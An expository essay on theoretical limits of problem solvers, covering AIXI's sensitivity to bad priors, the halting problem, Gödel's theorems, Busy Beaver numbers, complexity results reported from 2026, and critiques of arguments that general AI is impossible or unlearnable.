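AIXI has the highest universal intelligence by definition, but only if the agent and the measure use the same programming language to decide which environments are simple. With a bad choice of language, Solomonoff induction makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

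A *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any habit, such as always pressing the left button. The prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it presses anything else. If this world has ten times the weight of all the ordinary possibilities together, AIXI expects a reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from pressing right. If pressing left gives 0.4, AIXI will press left forever, even if pressing right would really have given 0.9. Its experience can never correct the prior, because the punishing world and the ordinary one give the same results for pressing left. Unlike a predictor, which sees the right answer after every guess, an agent sees only the results of the action it took.

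In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, a dogmatic prior makes AIXI predict only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than random guessing. With a suitable choice of language, AIXI's universal intelligence score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and the score of an agent that does nothing can be arbitrarily close to the highest. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

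AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, regardless of the language. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy, some environment rewards what that policy does and punishes any departure from it, just as one of the two worlds with doors rewards going left.

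Dogmatic priors seem absurd, and Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind their bad priors should count as unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory test for which languages are natural. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard language doesn't settle the question, because someone still has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter's result therefore shows that AIXI is the best agent only relative to a choice of prior that the theory doesn't justify. It leaves open how well AIXI would do with a sensible prior.

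### How often solvers would meet these problems

Each sequence in Putnam's argument defeats a particular predictor, but some other program predicts it perfectly, so none of them is a problem that nobody can solve. The argument also doesn't show how common such sequences are. A predictor that doesn't guess at random is wrong about every bit in exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit sequences and right about every bit in exactly one other.

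Whether a predictor will meet its defeating sequence in practice depends on how good it is. Alternation is common, as in day and night or left and right footsteps, so a predictor that fails on 101010... is a bad one. But if a predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, any sequence that defeats it must be more complex than that. The sequence Putnam's method produces may have no shorter description than "run this predictor and do the opposite", and there is no obvious reason why nature would contain many processes like that.

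An opponent might deliberately create a problem that defeats a particular solver. Lattimore and Hutter say the defeating environment they describe would be a serious problem if the world were adversarial, which in general it doesn't appear to be. They add that if the environment is itself a learning agent, it and the solver could enter an arms race of growing complexity. An opponent with a copy of the solver's program could run it before every move to predict what the solver would do. The solver could limit the damage by choosing at random, as Alice could when searching the boxes.

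Irreversible choices are a more realistic concern, because they can arise without an opponent. A castaway who finds an unfamiliar mushroom faces something very like the two doors. But she usually has some evidence, such as the mushroom's resemblance to kinds she knows or the sight of somebody else eating one. A more intelligent castaway could learn more from that evidence and would survive more often, but her intelligence would make no difference if there were no evidence.

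## Problems that no solver can settle, or settle in time

Putnam's argument uses a new sequence for each predictor, but in 1936 Alan Turing found a single class of problems that no program can solve in full. For other classes, a program exists but takes longer than anyone could wait. Mathematicians have proved some of these limits and only suspected others, several of which turned out to be false in the autumn of 2026.

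### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that counts up from ten without a limit runs forever. The *halting problem* is to work out, from a program's text and its input, whether it will ever stop. Suppose someone claims that a program H does this correctly in every case. The following steps produce a case that H gets wrong:

1. Write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
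2. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is "runs forever", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text.

D runs forever if H outputs "stops" for this case, and stops if H outputs "runs forever", so either answer is wrong. H also fails if it never outputs an answer.

This is the same trick as in Putnam's argument, but the conclusion is stronger. Every H has its own D, and all these Ds belong to a single class, that of every program with every input. That class is the welded lock in the table of keys and locks. Storing the right answer about D inside H doesn't help, because the patched program has a new D.

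In any single case, though, one of the two fixed answers is right, and people can sometimes find out which. For example, someone could write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and stops if it finds one. For decades nobody knew whether it would stop. Anthropic then proved the hypothesis, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), so the program runs forever, and showing this didn't require a general method for deciding whether programs halt.

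The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A device with 24 bits of memory has 2²⁴ possible configurations, or about 16.8 million. If it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. So the halting problem is solvable for any real computer, but a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 69 billion configurations, which is too many for anyone to wait for a repeat.

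### Gödel's theorem

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a program to check any proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and can express basic arithmetic, some statement of arithmetic is neither provable nor refutable in it. His version assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. B. Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. Gödel's second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

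The halting problem gives a quick proof of a similar result. Suppose a system proved only true statements and could prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it doesn't. Someone could then solve the halting problem by going through all possible proofs in order of length until they found one that settled whether the given program stops. Since nobody can solve the halting problem, there is some program that runs forever but that the system can't prove runs forever.

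Every system has some truths it can't prove. Each of these can be proved in some other system, and easily if someone adds it as an axiom, but it is hard to know which axioms to add.

### Busy Beaver numbers

In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó described a sequence of numbers that shows how quickly these limits appear. It concerns *Turing machines*, very simple computers that move along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. A machine has a few states, and its rules specify, for each state and each symbol on the current square, what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping, counting only machines that eventually stop when started on a tape of all 0s.

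With two states there are 12⁴ = 20,736 possible machines. One of the longest-running writes a 1 at every step. In state A, it moves right if it reads a 0 and left if it reads a 1, then switches to state B. In state B, it moves left and returns to state A if it reads a 0, and stops if it reads a 1.

| Step | State | Reads | Move | 1s on the tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | Right | 1 |
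| 2 | B | 0 | Left | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | Left | 2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | Left | 3 |
| 5 | A | 0 | Right | 4 |
| 6 | B | 1 | Right, then stop | 4 |

No two-state machine stops later than this, so S(2) = 6. The proved values, for S(1) through S(5), are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. An online collaboration proved the fifth in 2024, and a computer checked the proof.

The sixth Busy Beaver value is unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the record in 1964 was a machine that ran for at least 436 steps. Since June 2025, the lower bound has been 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, where 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. That number is the height of a second tower of 10s, whose value is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that nobody could physically write out such numbers in standard notation.

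Finding S(6) also requires determining whether each six-state machine that might run forever actually does. One of them, called Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 1.5, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It stops only if, at some point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. That looks very unlikely, but proving it never happens would need a new idea about sequences of this kind.

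S(n) is the most steps that any halting n-state Turing machine takes when it starts on a blank tape. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because we could run each n-state machine for S(n) steps and know that it would never halt if it was still running. This would also solve the halting problem for machines that are given an input, because a machine can start on a blank tape and write the input itself.

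No fixed set of axioms is enough either. Someone can build a machine that goes through every proof in ZFC, the set theory most mathematicians rely on, and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC can't prove this. If the machine has n states, ZFC therefore can't prove the value of S(n) either, because that value would settle whether the machine stops. theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on the social network Mathstodon, put the smallest known machine whose halting is independent of ZFC at 549 states in September 2026. Proving the value of S(549) would therefore need axioms that go beyond ZFC, and even those axioms couldn't prove the value of S(n) once n was large enough.

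A later post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a 192-state machine found in November with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The machine stops only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent. This doesn't lower the record for ZFC, which can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

### Do human mathematicians escape?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that the mind isn't a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose a formal system F produces everything a certain mathematician could ever prove. Gödel's method gives a sentence that F can't prove if F is consistent. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. She can therefore do something F can't, so F doesn't capture her mind.

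The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that the sentence is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To go further than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and people are not reliable judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, built a system on axioms he believed were truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction. A system that captured a whole human mind would be far harder to check than Frege's. If the mathematician merely assumes that F is consistent, a program can add the same assumption to its axioms.

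The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This limits Lucas in a way, but it hardly shows that everyone else has a more powerful mind. The replies defeat Lucas's argument that the mind is not a machine, but they don't settle whether it is one.

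### Problems that take too long

Some problem classes have a method that always works but takes too many steps. Suppose a method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and a computer carries out 10¹⁸ steps a second. At n = 100, the method needs about 1.27 × 10³⁰ steps, or about 40,000 years. In the same time, a computer twice as fast could solve a problem only one size larger, and a computer a million times faster could reach about n = 120. If the method took n³ steps instead, a millionfold increase in speed would allow problems 100 times as large.

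For some problem classes, no better method can avoid this much computation. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which shows that programs can solve strictly more problem classes when they have more time. For example, suppose the limit is n² steps, where n is the length of the input. A program D takes another program's text as input, runs that program on that text for up to n² steps, and gives the opposite of its yes-or-no answer. D needs extra time to keep track of the program it is running, but n³ steps are enough for long inputs. No program that always finishes within n² steps can match D's answers, because D gives the opposite answer when its input is that program's text.

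The same argument works with larger limits. Some classes of problems can be solved in about 2ⁿ steps but not in n², n¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power of n. One is the halting problem with a deadline, which asks whether a program stops within a given number of steps. A deadline of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes only 31 digits to write, but no general method can avoid a very long computation.

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an n × n board, where each side has one king and the number of other pieces grows with the board. They proved that any method for deciding whether White can force a win from a given position takes exponential time, meaning that the number of steps grows at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed positive power of n. Their proof shows how to build chess positions that imitate any computation in a large class, so a fast method for chess would also give fast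 methods for problems that the time hierarchy theorem shows have none.

The proof limits how computing time grows with n, which doesn't determine the time needed at any particular n. It therefore implies nothing about ordinary chess, where n is always 8. There are perhaps 10⁴⁴ or 10⁴⁵ legal positions, and a finite table could list the best move in each. Looking up a move would take almost no time, although nobody knows how to build or store the table.

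### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method that is nearly as fast as any other for the wide class of problems in which a program can check a proposed solution, such as solving a jigsaw puzzle or finding a password. The method runs all possible programs side by side, giving a program of ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the running time. It checks everything they print and stops at the first correct solution.

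If some ℓ-bit program finds and checks a solution in t steps, Levin's search needs about 2^ℓ × t steps. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the length of the program, not the size of the problem. So as problems get larger, the search stays within a constant factor of the fastest program, even if nobody has discovered that program.

The constant makes Levin's search impractical, as it did the approximation to Solomonoff induction that runs all programs in parallel. If the best program is 100 bits long and runs in one second, Levin's search takes about 4 × 10²² years, and most useful programs are much longer than 100 bits.

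Given enough time, Levin's search can solve every problem that has a checkable solution. It is therefore a universal solver for this class of problems, unless "solve" includes a time limit.

### Theorems and conjectures

Many famous limits on computing are conjectures. The table shows how some stood at the start of December 2026.

| Claimed limit | Status |
|---|---|
| No program solves the halting problem | Theorem (1936) |
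| Chess on an n × n board takes exponential time | Theorem (1981) |
| Permanents need more than any fixed power of n additions and multiplications | Theorem (November 2026) |
| Multiplying n-digit numbers takes about n log n steps | False (October 2026) |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | False (October 2026) |
| P ≠ NP | Open |

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of someone at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. But there are more than 10²⁶⁰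 ways to choose 300 people from just 1,000, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

Tens of thousands of other problems, including the travelling salesman problem, are equivalent to this one. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all, but no such method exists if P ≠ NP.

*3-SAT* is one of these equivalent problems. The task is to decide whether n variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, is satisfied. For example, a host might have to meet the condition "Ann or Bob comes, or Carl stays away" along with hundreds of similar ones. Trying every guest list takes 2ⁿ attempts. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed positive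 c. It is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and researchers have derived many other limits from it.

In late October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's method has an exponent proportional to n log log n/√(log n), apart from smaller factors. Divided by n, this exponent shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that, ignoring constants, it is still about 0.66 with 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary 18-page proof.

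The refutation has no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that the company's best method is the same as trying every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The other limits that researchers derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true.

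A proof of a new limit followed in November. The *determinant* of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, some with a plus sign and others with a minus sign. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad − bc. The *permanent* has only plus signs, so for the same table it is ad + bc. Programs can compute determinants quickly, even for large tables. On November 23 Anthropic proved that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can do the same for permanents, and OpenAI proved it later that day. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), an n × n permanent needs at least about 2 to the power of (log n)^(4/3) operations, ignoring constants in the exponent. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but it is far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses. Researchers had long seen the question as an easier step toward P versus NP, but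 the theorem covers only calculations made of additions and multiplications.

Experts disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the result on permanents. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Fortnow also believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, because it would have to rule out infinitely many possible algorithms and nobody has a good approach. A reader of his blog objected that mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, even though that also required ruling out every possible arrangement.

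### The Fourier transform

A *Fourier transform* converts samples of a signal, such as a recorded sound, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. Each of the N results depends on all N samples, so the obvious method takes about N² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N. For a million samples, this reduces a trillion operations to about 20 million.

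For 61 years, N log N operations was the benchmark for computing a Fourier transform, and some partial proofs suggested that it was the limit. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, mentions a 1973 proof by Jacques Morgenstern, which assumed that the calculation never multiplies by a constant larger than 1. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a method that drops this restriction and needs slightly fewer operations. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, stresses that the method is faster only in a very theoretical sense, with the power of log N falling from 1 to something like 0.9999999999999.

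The same release contained a similar result for multiplying whole numbers, which surprised the mathematician David Harvey even more. He had helped find the n log n method. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), he writes that people widely believed this method to be the best possible. He adds that most of the other remarkable results in the release "were at least supposed to be true".

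On November 24 OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform. About N√(log N) operations are enough, apart from an arbitrarily small extra power of log N, and no method of the same kind can use fewer than a constant times N√(log N). The theorem covers *linear circuits*, in which every operation multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. Morgenstern's theorem is still correct, since the new method doesn't meet his condition. Maier estimates that even a perfect version could save at most a factor of four or five on a million samples, because the gain is only √(log N). The theorem also doesn't count the time spent moving data, which is much of the running time of real programs.

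OpenAI's results on multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers) showed that experts had been too optimistic, whereas they had been too pessimistic about multiplying whole numbers. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, and Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the best possible exponent was 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Even a strong consensus about an unproved limit is therefore weak evidence about what a much better mathematician would find.

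### The worst case and the typical case

Even a proved limit usually concerns the hardest problems of each size. If P ≠ NP, every fast method for the travelling salesman problem fails on some lists of cities, but a delivery company may never encounter one of them. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. A company may also accept a route that is nearly the shortest. On ordinary maps, a fast method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always gives a route at most 50% longer than the shortest.

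Fortnow makes the same point about 3-SAT. P ≠ NP could be true while existing programs work well on the cases people care about. P could also equal NP, but the method that proves it could be too slow to use. If P = NP, Levin's search would already be such a method, since the number of steps it takes to find a solution would grow only as a fixed power of n.

The halting problem also has many easy cases. A program whose only loop runs ten times obviously stops, and software tools can prove the same about much more complicated programs. Such a tool can avoid mistakes by returning "don't know" when it finds no proof, and the theorem guarantees only that it will have to do this for some programs.

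Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from an investment firm, moves too quickly from hard problems to limits on any intelligence. It argues that a superintelligence would face hard problems on all sides, as people do, and that engineers could use them to build barriers for AI, as cryptographers do against thieves. The theorems hold however clever the solver is, but the essay's examples, which include the travelling salesman problem, are hard only if P ≠ NP, and then only in the worst case. Cryptography needs more than worst-case hardness, because a code that is easy to break for most keys is useless. Aaronson expects AI to discover some algorithms that will break codes now in use.

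### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argued that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from data, however good the data are.

Guerzhoy (2024) sets out van Rooij and colleagues' argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. A learner receives examples of situations and of what people did in them. It must find a program, within a length limit, that behaves like a human slightly more often than chance. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 possible replies to a question are ones a person might give. Picking a reply at random succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient learner can reliably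 find even such a program, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

Their proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be at least as hard as the problems in NP. Someone receives samples of inputs, each with a yes-or-no label, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to find out which. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a learner capable of producing human-like AI could be set to work on these samples. If it found a program that beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. Since Hirahara's problem is intractable, they conclude, no such learner exists. (This step also relies on an unproved conjecture much like P ≠ NP.)

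Guerzhoy replies that one symbol stands for the distribution of human situations and behaviour in the description of the problem, but for any distribution at all in the proof. A learner might do well on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's samples, just as a method for finding the summit of a mountain path can fail on a random list of heights. The proof establishes only that no efficient learner can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

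He also points out that the proof would work just as well with "recognising the objects in photographs" in place of "human-like AI". It would then show that no program could learn to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, although a neural network did so in 2012.

This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy considers whether someone could repair the proof by pointing to human behaviour that is hard to learn. For example, people can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, and their results might look random to a learner who sees only the inputs and outputs. But learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If somebody encrypts a message with a secret random key that is not in the data, no learner can predict the result, but no human observer could either.

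Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable. A valid proof that it isn't would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that no inductive bias suits it.

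## The argument that open-ended problems are beyond any algorithm

The halting problem and Gödel's theorem set proven limits, but these rarely matter in everyday life. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that even simple organisms can find new uses for the things around them and that no algorithm can. That limit would affect everyday tasks. If the argument is right, no machine equivalent to a Turing machine can have general intelligence.

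### The argument in four steps

Their central term is *affordance*, which the psychologist James Gibson introduced in 1966 for what an environment offers an agent, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. The uses of an object are one kind of affordance, and the argument about them runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
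2. An algorithm can handle only what somebody has listed in advance, along with whatever follows from the list.
3. Open-ended problems call for uses that nobody has listed.
4. Therefore, no algorithm has general intelligence.

To support the first premise, Roli and colleagues consider an engine block. Its designers meant it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Knowing one use doesn't let anyone deduce the next, because a paperweight only has to be heavy, while a coconut cracker needs a hard corner. Roli and colleagues call the number of uses "indefinite", meaning that nobody can know the uses beforehand, not necessarily that there are infinitely many.

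The second premise rests on the fact that every program works with some *ontology*, meaning the kinds of things, properties and operations it can represent. A planning program can work out that an engine block opens coconuts, but only if it has the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners and that coconuts are breakable, and the rule that breakable things break against such corners. Roli and colleagues compare a program to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, but a child with sticky tape and a knife can do things with them that no rule about fitting bricks together covers.

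The example for the third premise is a leaking ceiling. Someone wraps a cork in a wax-soaked rag, stuffs it into the hole and holds it there with duct tape. None of these things is meant for mending ceilings, and the repair uses only some of the properties of each.

### Can anyone list the uses of an engine block?

In a literal sense, a very short program can list every use of an object that can be described in 200 letters and spaces. It only has to print every possible text of that length. There are about 10²⁸⁶ such texts, and one of them describes cracking a coconut on an engine block. The list would include uses that nobody has thought of yet, but it would be worthless, because almost all of it would be gibberish and nothing would mark the good ideas.

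So the first premise has to mean that nobody can pick out the useful entries in advance. That seems true, since what counts as useful depends on what people will want and what else they will have available. But this is a claim about foresight, and Roli and colleagues use it to reach a conclusion about computation, that no Turing machine can do everything an organism does. They have no proof of this comparable to Turing's for the halting problem. People often can't predict what a program will produce, even though its output is computable.

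The premise is also as true of people as of machines. No engineer could list every use of an engine block either. If this stops machines but not people, the second premise must explain why.

### Does an algorithm need a list?

The second premise is false if taken narrowly. Nobody gave a pocket calculator a list of sums, yet it can add two numbers that no one has ever added before. A program can also find a use for an object that nobody listed in advance. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut, and it has a camera, a set of scales and a program that simulates how solid objects behave when they collide. It simulates striking the coconut against everything in the garage, and the corner of the engine block gives the best result. No programmer entered "coconut opener" as a category, and the method would work equally well on an object invented after the program was finished.

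Roli and colleagues would probably answer that this use was already implicit in the program's ontology, since they claim that an algorithm can't find properties its designers didn't consider "at least implicitly". But if "implicitly" covers everything that follows from a good model of solid objects, it covers nearly every mechanical use of anything, and the premise is true but doesn't limit the machine much.

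Some problems require a change of representation. In a number riddle like one that Roli and colleagues reproduce, 8809 is worth 6 and 2172 is worth 0. Arithmetic doesn't help, because the answer is the number of closed loops in the printed digits: two in each 8, one in the 0 and one in the 9. A program needs a picture of the page to solve this, because the numbers alone don't include the shapes of the digits. With the picture, it can find the answer by trying other programs in order of length, as Levin's search does. "Count the enclosed white areas" is a fairly short program, so the search would reach it eventually, even if nobody had specified that loops matter.

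Roli and colleagues also argue that all algorithms operate deductively and that even induction works only with categories the learner already has. Someone who concludes from many sightings that all ravens are black must already have the categories "raven" and "black". Every step of a program does follow from its rules, but those rules can generate guesses, and the guesses can include new categories, as in the riddle.

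Giving the program a body doesn't help, in their view. They imagine a robot whose goal is to open coconuts and whose only available tool is an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it would not identify this as relevant and "move to the left" as irrelevant. If the solution takes several steps and none of them brings visible progress, the robot could find it only by luck.

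This is a good description of random search. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six actions, and trying one a minute would take almost two years. Twenty steps would be hopeless. But a robot that can predict the results of its actions doesn't have to carry them all out, and one with a suitable inductive bias will try the promising sequences first. The difficulty is therefore the cost of searching, which a crow has to overcome as well. (Roli and colleagues credit New Caledonian crows with solving problems of this kind.)

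In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) shares much of their view of life but thinks that language models avoid this difficulty. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 words, far too many to compare. A language model doesn't compare them, because it has learned from billions of documents which words plausibly come next in a given context and selects only from continuations likely to be relevant.

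### Who sets the terms and the goals?

Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that neural networks find patterns nobody listed. They reply that designers still fix the network's ontology indirectly, by choosing the data, the algorithm and the measure of success. Without this guidance, a network would have to treat every accidental regularity as meaningful, and so would learn nothing.

The no-free-lunch theorem for learning supports that point, but it applies to animals too, because an animal's senses and instincts are also biases that it didn't choose. Roli and colleagues think organisms are different because they maintain themselves. The parts of a cell keep producing and repairing one another, so some things are good for the cell and others are bad, and its goals come from this. Nothing is good or bad for an algorithm in this sense, so they conclude that it can't want anything and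 has no point of view from which some facts are relevant.

This may be a real difference between cells and current software. *A Matter of Time* draws a similar contrast between an organism and a thermostat, whose function comes from its user, but adds that this alone does not separate every organism from every possible machine. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that their argument might not apply to computing devices made of living cells.

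Whether a machine can set its own goals is a separate question from whether it can solve problems. A solver has to meet a problem's standard of success, whoever chose it. The robot in the coconut example, for example, already has its goal. Roli and colleagues connect the two questions through their definition of general intelligence. That definition, taken from a 2020 book by Roitblat, includes defining and adjusting one's own goals, so a machine without goals of its own lacks general intelligence by definition, however many problems it solves.

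They also concede that it may be impossible to tell by observation whether a system is a true agent or a sophisticated algorithm imitating one, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account of agency explains more about living things. That could be a good reason for biologists to accept it, but it doesn't matter to someone who only needs a leaking roof repaired.

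The third premise is true of the leaking ceiling but not of every open-ended problem. For example, Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of switches requires no moves outside the list.

Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would be too strong. They would show only that every algorithm misses some uses, which is a version of the claim that every solver fails on some problem. Roli and colleagues compare their result to Gödel's theorem, and point out that mathematicians still rely on number theory because the statements it can't prove or disprove seldom matter in practice. They add that someone can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it missed. If the missed uses are that rare, a machine could miss them all and still outperform people at almost everything.

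The argument's best empirical evidence comes from *artificial life*, the attempt to evolve digital organisms inside a computer. In a simulation called Avida, programs copy themselves, compete for resources and sometimes become parasites. But such simulations always seem to get stuck at some level of complexity, and the creatures in Avida can live only on the food sources that programmers put there. This suggests a limit on closed simulated worlds, but it is weaker evidence about a program that interacts with the real world, which contains many things the programmers didn't put there.

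### A bound on new information

In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about closed systems. Like Legg, they measure the information in a sequence by K, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have a small K, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than store them all.

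Hegelich and colleagues consider a system that keeps replacing its concepts and rules with new ones. Call its successive versions F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, and let Hₙ be the whole history up to Fₙ. They define open-ended development as requiring each version to add at least some fixed amount of information, c, that no short program could compute from the earlier versions. (The exact condition includes a small logarithmic term.) It follows that

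K(Hₙ) ≥ K(H₀) + cn.

Now suppose that the system starts in a fixed state, follows fixed computable rules and receives nothing from outside. Anyone who has the rules, the starting state and the number n can then reproduce the whole history by running the system. This gives

K(Hₙ) ≤ K(rules and starting state) + 2 log₂ n + a constant.

The first quantity grows in proportion to n and the second grows only logarithmically, so the two statements can't both stay true. For example, if the rules and starting state take 10,000 bits and each version must add one bit, there is no conflict after 1,000 steps. After 20,000 steps the history would have to contain at least 20,000 bits, but the system can have produced only about 10,029, ignoring the constants. So no closed system of this kind can add new information at a steady rate forever.

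The proof is sound, but K is a poor measure of discovery. A short program can print the digits of pi forever, so by this measure even the digits nobody has seen yet contain almost no information. A short program can also search through all proofs in order of length, so even a thousand-page proof has a description only slightly longer than the theorem it proves. A closed machine could prove every provable theorem, one after another, without exceeding the bound. Coin flips, however, raise K by one bit each, although nobody learns anything from them.

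Hegelich and colleagues accept that a short program can generate every possible history, just as one can print every possible text. They reply that an intelligent system has to commit to one history, and that identifying the right one takes information. This is correct if the program has no way to test which one is right. But a proof checker is a short program, and it can pick out the valid proofs from any number of texts.

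According to Hegelich and colleagues, a system can escape the bound only if its language, its rules, its description of itself or the outside information available to it changes over time. Changes that the system computes for itself already follow from its starting state, so the bound seems to cover them too. Outside information does escape the bound. A robot whose sensors deliver just one unpredictable bit per second receives about 31.5 million new bits a year, and the limit on its history rises by the same amount.

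Hegelich and colleagues write that the bound is not specific to artificial systems, so it doesn't separate organisms from algorithms. They write that human knowledge grows because people exchange information and store it in writing and institutions. Linking several closed machines would not be enough, since together they would form one larger closed machine.

### What AI systems do with open-ended problems

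Roli and colleagues write that "algorithms cannot jury-rig". A single clear success can refute a claim that machines never do a certain thing, but a failure supports it only weakly, because a later system may succeed. Tests can't settle whether a universal solver is possible, because successes always leave other problems untried and one system's failures don't show what another could do.

Roli and colleagues use mathematics as an example of discovery that no algorithmic search fully captures. They cite Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and compared the work to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found the light switch in each. They consider each of these insights non-algorithmic.

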